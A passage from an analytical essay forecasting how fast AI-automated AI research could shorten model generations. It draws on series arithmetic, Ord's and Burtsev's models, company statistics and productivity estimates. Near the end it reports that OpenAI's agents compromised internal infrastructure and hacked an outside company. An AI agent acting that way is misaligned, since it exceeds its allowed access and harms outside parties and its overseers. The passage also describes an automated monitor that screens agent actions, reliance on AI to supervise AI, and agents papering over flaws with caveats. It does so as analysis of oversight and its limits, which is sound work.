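The Zeno condition is easier to judge with numbers. Here are four ways in which generation times could fall from 8 months.

| Series | First five generation times, in months | Time until generation 10 | Time until generation 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 15.98 months | 16 months | 16 months |
| Each 10% shorter | 8, 7.2, 6.5, 5.8, 5.2 | 52 months | just under 80 months | 80 months |
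| 8 divided by n | 8, 4, 2.7, 2, 1.6 | 23 months | 41 months | no finite total |
| Halving down to a floor of 2 | 8, 4, 2, 2, 2 | 28 months | 208 months | no finite total |

If each interval is shorter than the last by the same percentage, however small, the total time is finite. It equals the first interval divided by that percentage. With a first interval of 8 months, halving gives 8/0.5, or 16 months; a 10 per cent cut gives 8/0.1, or 80 months; and a 1 per cent cut gives 8/0.01, or 800 months.

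In the series 8/n, the intervals also shrink towards zero, but too slowly to give a finite total. Generations 3 and 4 together take more than 4 months, because each takes at least 2. Generations 5 to 8 also take more than 4 months in total, because each takes at least 1. The next eight generations add at least another 4 months, as do the next sixteen, and so on, so the total grows without limit.

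If the interval between generations can't shrink below a minimum, the first three generations match the halving schedule, and later ones arrive at a steady rate of six a year.

Over any period that people plan for, the size of the early cuts matters much more than whether the infinite series has a finite sum. The series that shrinks by 10 per cent has a singularity at 80 months and 8/n has none, yet 8/n is far ahead for almost the whole time. It gets to generation 10 in 23 months instead of 52. Its total passes 80 months only with the 12,367th generation, when a generation takes less than half an hour. Any real process would have reached some minimum generation time by then.

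### Why early data can't settle it

Intervals of 8 and then 4 months fit pure halving, 8/n, and halving down to a floor. A third interval could in principle separate the first two, since it would be 2 months under pure halving and about 2.7 under 8/n, a difference of about 20 days. But the dates METR reported for Anthropic's internal models were uncertain by up to a month or two, and dates that imprecise couldn't show a 20-day difference. Even a third interval of exactly 2 months would fit both pure halving and halving down to a floor.

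A fourth interval would help more, because it would be 1 month under pure halving but 2 months in the other two series. The ratio of each interval to the one before also helps, because it stays at 0.5 under pure halving but rises in 8/n from 0.5 to 0.67, then 0.75 and 0.8, so each cut is proportionally smaller than the last. Exact dates for four or five generations would therefore show whether a company had followed the halving schedule *so far*.

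Observed generation times would not be enough to show whether a singularity was coming. Changing any finite number of intervals changes the total by a finite amount, so whether the total is finite depends entirely on the intervals that nobody has seen yet. Generation times could halve ten times in a row and then stop shrinking, or stay at 8 months for a decade and then start to halve.

Ord makes the same point about returns to research, which many people measure to find out whether progress will accelerate. Neither strong nor weak returns over some stretch of progress settle whether a singularity is coming, because later changes in returns can reverse the result. He would still count strong returns as limited evidence for a singularity, but would also look at how the returns are changing and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation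 times, with separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

In one of his examples, a measure of AI capability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. That is faster than exponential, and a model built on powers of A would predict a singularity. But if the growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would be more than a thousand times its starting level after one year and about three trillion times after two, but it would never become infinite.

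Rough measurements of AI capability make the problem worse, because a tiny difference in how fast the intervals shrink can decide whether their total is finite, as the cases 1/n and 1/n^1.01 show. Ord concludes that if a process appears to be anywhere near the border between finite and infinite totals, it will be extremely hard to tell which side it is on.

Speed is also a poor guide to whether progress is amplifying itself. Burtsev argues that more chips, money or researchers can produce rapid progress without any self-amplification. A process that has just started to amplify itself may also look like ordinary acceleration at first. Telling the two apart would require measuring, over several development cycles, how much each improvement adds to the next and how quickly research gets harder.

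### How the result depends on the measure

Whether progress counts as "exponential" in these arguments can depend on how it is measured, as the example of chess ratings showed. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains a steady 100 points a year therefore improves linearly in rating, while its odds grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 each year.

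Growth can be faster than exponential on one scale and slower than exponential on another. If a quantity grows as e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months since the start, its doubling times get shorter. Its logarithm, 0.05t², takes longer to double each time, because t has to increase by about 41 per cent for each new doubling. Two forecasters using these different scales might therefore look at the same AI systems and reach different conclusions, one finding "super-exponential progress" and the other slowing growth.

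Whether there is a singularity depends much less on this choice of scale. If a quantity passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm, and the generation times are the same on either scale. The theorem's two conditions therefore lead to the same conclusion for capability and for its logarithm, which is an advantage over arguments about whether a curve is exponential.

Some measures still give misleading infinities. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If a system failed on 1 task in 100, then 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 10,000, with each tenfold improvement taking half as long as the one before, the average number of tasks between failures would go to infinity on a fixed date. By then the success rate would have risen from 99 per cent to 100 per cent, which would be useful but would not make the system infinitely intelligent. Ord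 calls this a *coordinate singularity*, a term from physics for an infinity that comes only from the choice of measure.

METR's widely cited time horizon has a similar weakness. It rates an AI model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model that could do tasks of that kind perfectly at any length would have an infinite horizon, but it might still be uncreative or need far more examples than a person does to learn something new. Computational efficiency, which many economic models of this process track instead of intelligence, has a milder form of the problem. Ord notes that even unlimited efficiency might not produce a system that beats people at everything. Current training methods might still fail on work whose quality no program can easily score.

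### The path Ord thinks plausible

Ord describes a path in four phases that he considers quite plausible, in which generation times fall for a while and then stop falling.

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work, which brings the generation time down. The growth rate rises throughout this phase, so progress is faster than exponential.
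3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
4. Capability approaches some upper limit, and growth slows to a plateau.

Suppose that each generation in the series with a floor of 2 months doubles capability. Capability then rises 2.8-fold a year when a generation takes 8 months and 64-fold a year when it takes 2 months. Generation times fall for only 14 months, and during that period they match the halving schedule exactly. A forecaster who extrapolated from them would expect the next generation to take 1 month and the one after that two weeks, but every later generation would take 2 months.

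Growth after that depends on how much each generation adds. If every generation improves capability by the same proportion, growth becomes exponential, which Ord finds quite plausible. If each one adds only a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. He also points out that the growth rate would rise more slowly towards the end of the second phase. Any simple formula for accelerating growth would therefore fit only part of that phase.

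Several limits could cause the plateau. Even the best possible neural network may use its computing power much less efficiently than some other design would. The available data may lack information about whole areas of life, particularly what people know but never write down. A system could also become harder to improve as it grows more complex. These limits take effect at very different levels of intelligence, so the process could stop well short of the greatest intelligence that physics allows.

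A low limit could remove the third phase, the long run of machine-speed growth, if capability levelled off before the generation time reached its floor. Ord is not even sure that there would be a second phase. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview he gave while writing the paper, he said that almost everyone expects progress to flatten out eventually, but that it was unclear whether it would bend upwards first, even with AI systems that could replace every human researcher. He thought an intelligence explosion unlikely, but credible enough to be one of the biggest issues in AI.

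In Burtsev's model, the delay stays fixed, and the process stops amplifying itself instead when research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. A new architecture or training method could open up opportunities and restart the process, so rapid progress could come in several bursts with slower periods between them. Ord's four phases would then describe one of those bursts.

### Fast progress without a singularity

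The process could still be fast and dangerous. Burtsev ran a set of scenarios with a fixed delay of half a year and measured the time between two levels of capability, one representing human-level AI and the other AI far beyond it. Without feedback from AI to research, the interval was 72 years. With the strongest feedback he tried, it was under six months. The settings are illustrations, not estimates, but they show that feedback can shorten the transition from a lifetime to a few months even if the delay stays the same.

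Ord warns at the end of his paper that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made progress ten times as fast and the speed-up never increased, the curve of progress would keep its shape, but each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace.

A constant tenfold speed-up would also stay ahead of the halving schedule for nearly all of its 16 months. If the speed-up came entirely from shorter generations, each would take 0.8 months instead of 8. Seventeen generations would arrive in the first 14 months, compared with three on the halving schedule. The halving schedule would overtake it less than a minute before the end of month 16.

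Ord worries that AI capabilities may speed up more than the work that keeps them under control, such as safety research and government decisions. People would also have less chance to learn from the problems moderately powerful systems cause before much more powerful ones arrived. The gap between competitors would widen too. A company one year behind the leader would be ten years behind at the old rate of progress, which could let the leader take everything.

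For this reason, the growth rate may matter more than the exact type of curve. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord remarked that an exponential could double every week or every decade, and that theoretical analysis often gives little indication of which. He cited Davidson's rule of thumb that AI might compress about five years of progress into one year before levelling off. If the previous five years of progress had been compressed this way, the result would have been very disruptive, but the technology would have been fairly manageable. The next five years of progress could also end with a fairly manageable technology, or they could take AI past the point where people can control it.

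## Whether humans have left the loop

The halving schedule assumes that AI systems take over all the work of AI research and development. By November 2026 they had not done so at Anthropic or OpenAI, the two companies that have published the most figures on the subject. People there still chose the research directions and supplied most of the main ideas, but AI was doing far more of the other work than in January.

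Anthropic tracks human involvement with a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI leads, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

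Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two training methods is better. At AL3, the researcher and the AI write the code together, and the researcher corrects mistakes along the way. At AL4, the researcher asks for the comparison and checks the result. At AL5, the AI decides that the comparison is worth making, runs it and builds the better method into the next model. Research is fully automated when the AI does every task at AL5.

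### Why the last tenth of the work matters

If a generation needs 8 months of work and people do 10 per cent of it, their part takes 0.8 months, or about 24 days, and AI does the other 7.2 months. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, the total falls to about 1.5 months, a speed-up of 5.3. If it becomes a hundred times as fast, the speed-up is 9.2. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the 24 days of human work, so the speed-up cannot exceed ten. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

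Now suppose that the AI's speed doubles with every generation.

| Generation | AI's part, in months | People's part | Total | Halving schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.8 | 1.03 | 0.25 |

The first three generations stay fairly close to the schedule. By the sixth, human work takes up nearly four fifths of the total, and each new generation takes about four times as long as scheduled.

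This limit applies only if the AI has to wait for people. If researchers read earlier results while agents run new experiments, the human work adds little or no delay. People can also hand over more of their tasks. In this example, staying on the halving schedule would require their 24 days to shrink to 12 in the next generation, then 6, then 3. So the schedule could hold for a few generations without full automation, as long as the human work that delays the AI keeps halving.

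Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as AI wrote more of the company's code, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company now has an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change. A test on past changes found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chatbot site. The reviewer takes over some of the checking, but people still do much of it.

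### What share of the work AI does

On Epoch AI's scale, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic published these numbers in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and calculated them from Slack messages and other internal records. No standard method for this exists yet, and using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk, as Anthropic acknowledges in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

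The share of work AI does is also hard to convert into a speed-up. Suppose a project used to take 100 days of human work. AI now leads the work that took 26 of those days, helps with the work that took 64, and does nothing for the other 10. If the AI-led work takes no human time and AI help halves the time for the 64, the project takes 42 days, a speed-up of about 2.4. AI help saves 32 days and AI-led work saves 26. The AI-led work alone would give a speed-up of only 1.35.

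The guess that help halves the time is arbitrary, but Anthropic staff also told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them rather than through fully autonomous contributions, according to the findings that thezvi quotes. METR, which interviewed about 15 key employees and saw internal documents on autonomous research, found some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, including, in his summary, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

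Todd, also quoted by thezvi, extrapolated the steep trend in Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. A measured trend supports the first projection, but the second requires work to move from AL4 to AL5, and Anthropic found no area at AL5, so there is no trend at that level to extrapolate.

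Claude's share of the code is much higher than its share of the research. In May 2026 it wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90 per cent or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. Even a high share of the code can bring only a modest gain in productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in a 2025 post that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code of little value.

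### Which tasks AI can finish alone

OpenAI's agents are completing a larger share of research tasks without human help, according to the company's November 2026 post *Research acceleration*. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

The rates vary greatly by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's post with others reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows cover broad categories and others cover single tasks.

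| Kind of work | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

These rates are still too low for long chains of work. If a project had five tasks in a row, each with an independent 46 per cent chance of success, the agents would complete all five without help about one time in fifty. To finish nine such projects out of ten, they would need to succeed at about 98 per cent of the tasks.

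OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise since March may also overstate how much the agents improved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post with the same main title, says that earlier in the year the company measured success by having an AI classifier judge each session. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which could tilt the results towards work that is easy to check. Over the previous six months, more than half of the *successful* four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

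Even so, researchers rely heavily on the agents. By mid-October more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times, and over a tenth ran at least 16. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months to keep the best coding agents. When asked separately about compute, the median respondent would have given up 30 per cent of the team's supply.

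### Who chooses what to work on

The main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models came mostly from people. Its pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some of the ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

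Anthropic tested this kind of judgement on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred the choice of the best model of November 2025 51 per cent of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 per cent of the time. On another 127 moments where the researcher's choice had been strong, it preferred the models' choices only about 20 per cent of the time.

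AI can already do very well when people set the goal and the scoring. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

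Agents did badly in a test with a less precise goal. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how a team based at Princeton gave agents the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of credits and compute. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions, but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own automated reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats. The test produced only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a similar result from November, when none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee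 on ordinary work from its own office.

Anthropic argues that AI can speed up research even if it lacks research judgement, because breakthrough ideas arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI does well. If people spend their time choosing directions, which is a small part of the work, each person can steer much more research than before. That supports a large speed-up, but by Amdahl's law the time people take to choose directions still limits it. For the intervals between generations to keep halving, people would also have to choose directions faster and faster, or leave the choice to AI.

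### From eight times the code to twice the research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated that research must have become more than twice as fast for people to produce that much code, although he notes that others at METR disagree.

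Kwa treats a researcher's output Y as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

Y = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β).

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. He assumes that AI gives no help with the other work. If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^½, or about 2.8.

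This formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, and it fixes how much. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a more general formula in which σ measures how easily one can replace the other.

| How easily code replaces other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
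| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The result barely changes, because people choose how to spend their time. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers spend less time coding. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would also free up a lot of time for the other work. If extra code is very useful, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to explain the increase. The close match is partly a coincidence, because the effect of σ almost cancels out when code output rises to about 7.4 times its earlier level, which is close to eight.

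The calculation also rules out the possibility that code and other work must grow in fixed proportion. Even if coding took no time, researchers who used to spend half their time on it could only double their other work. They would then need only twice as much code, but Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much.

Kwa's result depends more on whether a line of code is worth as much as before. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, his estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Assuming 1.83 times as many lines per task reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4, and the research speed-up to between 1.8 and 2.1.

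People may also now write code that they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a chart of how the tasks in a project depend on one another. Such code might take a twentieth of the time it once would have and still add very little. And researchers may spend more time on coding than is useful because they enjoy it.

His central estimate after these corrections is about 2.5. The share β matters at least as much. In the simple formula, the speed-up is 2 if coding used to take a third of researchers' time, and about 1.7 if it took a quarter. But AI probably helps with some of the other work too. If it makes that work 1.3 times as fast, the original figure of 2.8 rises to 3.2.

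Even if research staff work 2.8 times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by less, because experiments also need compute. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which research progress depends on staff speed to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, the formula gives research that is about 1.8 times as fast.

### What staff say about their own productivity

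Surveys of Anthropic's staff give much higher figures than Kwa's. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by the time of METR's investigation, people using the best internal model put the figure at about 12 on average, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figure of 12 came from informal Slack polls and interviews.

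It isn't clear what it means for AI to make employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test. The claim is true if the company would be equally happy to keep AI or to give it up and have everyone work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The post calls it very unlikely that Mythos Preview meets this test, and gives a guess of about 1.55 times instead.

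Respondents may have answered an easier question than the one they were asked. Some may have thought that redoing last week's work without AI would take four times as long, but without AI they would have done different work. Others may have compared AI to having four times as many colleagues, which helps much less than having the same people work four times as fast, because extra colleagues have to coordinate and can't always split up a task.

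The Redwood post also calculates how much AI progress would speed up if AI really made staff four times as fast. Research on algorithms and other methods would go about 2.15 times as fast, by the same formula Kwa uses. The post attributes two thirds of AI progress to such research and one third to larger training runs, which faster staff don't enlarge. Overall progress would therefore be ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times as fast. To double it, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October. If AI's help to staff explained all of that, its true effect would lie between the factor of 1.55 that Redwood guessed in the spring and the 12 that staff reported in the autumn.

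METR has found that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the results. The developers thought afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with it. They had overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the claimed fourfold gain by the same factor would leave a gain of about 2.7, but there is no reason to expect the error to stay the same size. The tools in the trial were also far weaker than those of 2026. Kwa notes that METR could not run a similar trial later because developers so strongly preferred to work with AI.

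Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers with more careful questions. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question's wording. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. The survey used a convenience sample, and only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so the results may not be typical even of technical workers.

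Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had also used a staff survey. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that this earlier survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of the number of respondents, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic says that the true gain at the time of the March poll was probably somewhat below four. The rise from 4 to 12 in about half a year probably means that AI became more useful, since even careless answers should reflect a change that large, but it doesn't show that AI became three times as useful.

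### Whether more agents get in each other's way

A laboratory that runs out of human researchers can start more AI agents, but Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that doing so will help less and less. He expects AI to become central to AI development, but with friction that grows as companies add agents and compute. He thinks progress will seem closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

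Much of the slowdown comes from human supervision. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could come up with 300 useful tasks a day. The agents are also copies of the same model or similar ones, so they tend to try the same solutions. If useful work grew with the square root of the number of agents, for example, a laboratory would need four times as many agents to double its research.

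Lambert also thinks the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. He estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty of good post-training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at something else. People will also keep deciding which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute.

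Better agents can reduce some of this friction. OpenAI's teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, which OpenAI links to agents getting better at troubleshooting. One team dropped its sessions to work on other improvements to its systems. Agents can also delegate to other agents, so one person doesn't have to think of all 300 tasks. At Anthropic, staff have had to correct or take over from Claude less and less often over the past year, even on the most open-ended work. METR found no major bottleneck there that would stop further progress within 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

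Most of this evidence concerns troubleshooting and engineering, where it is usually obvious whether something works. It doesn't refute Lambert's point about similar agents repeating one another's ideas. OpenAI's researchers used about 11 times as much agent time in October as in May, but the company does not expect the overall pace of progress to rise as much as measures like this one. If the extra agents mostly do work that wasn't worth doing before, progress could speed up much less than agent time grows.

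### When people decide to slow down

Even if AI could do all the work, people could still delay the next model. A safety review takes time, and a company may decide not to train or use a model at all.

A delayed launch slows the loop much only if it also delays the use of the model inside the company. Anthropic's researchers were reporting large gains from Mythos Preview in March 2026, before the company announced it in April. A review that delayed the announcement by another two months would have kept the model from customers but not from the people building its successor. The lost revenue might have slowed research a little by leaving less money for chips.

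Checks during training can delay the loop. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and hacked Hugging Face, an outside company. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to launch. It has since moved safety work earlier in development and now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

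On 7 August OpenAI restricted its Astra models again, after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on them fell by another 59 per cent over the following week, but researchers offset about 85 per cent of the drop by moving computing power to other models. A pause on one model can therefore delay that model without much slowing the company's research as a whole. The next generation may still arrive later if the other models are less useful for building it.

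Some oversight hardly slows the loop. An automated monitor checks every action by the agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform before they take it, usually within seconds. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' actions afterwards and sends about 50 of the most serious cases a week to people. Requiring a person to approve every decision would slow research enormously. As the loop speeds up, companies increasingly have to choose between waiting for people and relying on AI to supervise AI.

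Company leaders have also called for a slower pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did so in an essay on 12 September, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, joined him within days. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already asked companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and rejected new rules, according to *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary).

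None of this had visibly slowed Anthropic by late October, when METR finished its investigation. Six weeks was probably too short for the essay to measurably affect models already in development. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but it worries that stopping alone would mostly change which company is ahead.

To step in at the right time, people also need to know how fast research is going. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR said in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration overall.

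The same delay would matter more with each generation on a halving schedule. If every generation included a two-week pause like OpenAI's, the pause would add about 6 per cent to a generation that otherwise takes 8 months and double the length of one that otherwise takes two weeks.

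## How much of the cycle faster research can shorten

Research is only part of producing a new model. Suppose, for illustration, that a generation takes 8 months: 4 of research, 3 of training and 1 of testing. If research time halves with each generation and the other stages take as long as before, the next generation will take 6 months, but halving the interval would require 4.

| Generation | Research | Training | Testing | Total | Halving schedule |
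|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | 8 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 |

Faster research can't cut the total below the 4 months that training and testing take. Even the second generation could keep to the halving schedule only if its research took no time.

If training time halves as well, the totals are 8, 4.5, 2.75 and about 1.9 months, approaching the one month that testing takes. These are much closer to the schedule, but the fourth generation is supposed to take one month in total, and testing alone would take that long. To stay on schedule, a company would have to halve the length of every stage with each generation.

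The stages can overlap, but while the new model is still training, an older and weaker one has to do the research.

### What sets the length of a training run

A training run is a large amount of arithmetic that a developer spreads over many chips. To a first approximation,

training time = total operations / (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second).

If a training run needs 10²⁶ operations and each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run takes about 96 days on 30,000 chips and about 29 days on 100,000. A company can shorten a run by giving it more chips, but it then has fewer left for experiments and customers.

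Adding chips also shortens training by less and less. Training adjusts the network's parameters in a long series of steps, and each step starts from the result of the last. With more chips, the developer can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount, more text hardly improves the step, so training still needs about as many steps.

Reinforcement learning also involves waiting, because an agent has to finish a task before the grader can score it. If each round of attempts takes six hours and the model needs 200 rounds in a row, the run takes 50 days no matter how many chips it uses. Developers can reduce the delay by starting new attempts before the slowest ones finish. But rounds could get longer as developers train models on longer tasks.

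Developers also have some choice over how long a training run takes. They can get a model sooner by training it with less compute, but it will be weaker. They have mostly chosen to use more compute instead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

Forethought's estimate of about three months for a leading training run dates from March 2025, when the gap between leading models was closer to one or two years. More recent figures are scarce because laboratories usually keep even the amount of compute secret for competitive reasons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the best recent clue in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 4 December 2026). He writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026,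 including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations. Many used considerably less, and the figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models.

A run of that size would take less than a month on 100,000 of the chips in the example. Kaplan's figure doesn't show how long the real runs took, since that depends on how many chips Anthropic used. But it suggests that a company with enough chips could train a very good model in well under three months.

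### Spending efficiency on speed

If better software halves the compute needed for a given result, a developer can train an equally good model in half the time, or train for as long as before and get a better one. Karpathy's AI agent used all of its improvements to shorten the training run of the small GPT-2-level chatbot.

A laboratory can also split the gain between a shorter training run and a more capable model. Here are three ways to use an eightfold improvement in training efficiency, starting from a three-month run. The last column shows how much compute the old methods would need to get the same result.

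| Use of the gain | Length of the run | Effective compute in the model |
|---|---|---|
| All on a better model | 3 months | 8 times as much |
| Some on each | 6 weeks | 4 times as much |
| All on speed | 11 days | unchanged |

For each generation to arrive in half the time of the last, training runs must get shorter and the AI researcher must get better, so each generation's improvement in software has to be split between the two.

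Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much extra software progress this takes. The note, which Forethought describes as rough, starts at the point where AI has fully automated AI research. Its central guess is that software efficiency must then double about five times before software progress goes twice as fast, although the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. Those five doublings make the AI researchers better but leave the training run as long as before. A sixth doubling, used entirely for speed, halves the run. The whole cycle therefore takes half as long after six doublings instead of five.

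On this estimate, retraining is a fairly small obstacle. Progress still accelerates, but each step of the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. The effect is larger in more extreme scenarios. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace of progress without retraining, it would take two doublings with retraining.

For each generation to take half as long as the last, each must improve efficiency 64-fold (six doublings), compared with 32-fold if retraining took no time. So Forethought's central estimate supports acceleration, but it makes halving the time at every generation look very demanding.

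The argument also assumes that developers can keep spreading a training run over their chips as it gets shorter. If the steps that must happen in sequence set a minimum length for the run, greater efficiency can't shorten it below that minimum. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could then slow progress much more.

Forethought also built a simple simulation, in which the delay matters much more. It starts with a newly trained AI that can do all of the research, and with software already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table gives the number of months until simulated capability goes to infinity.

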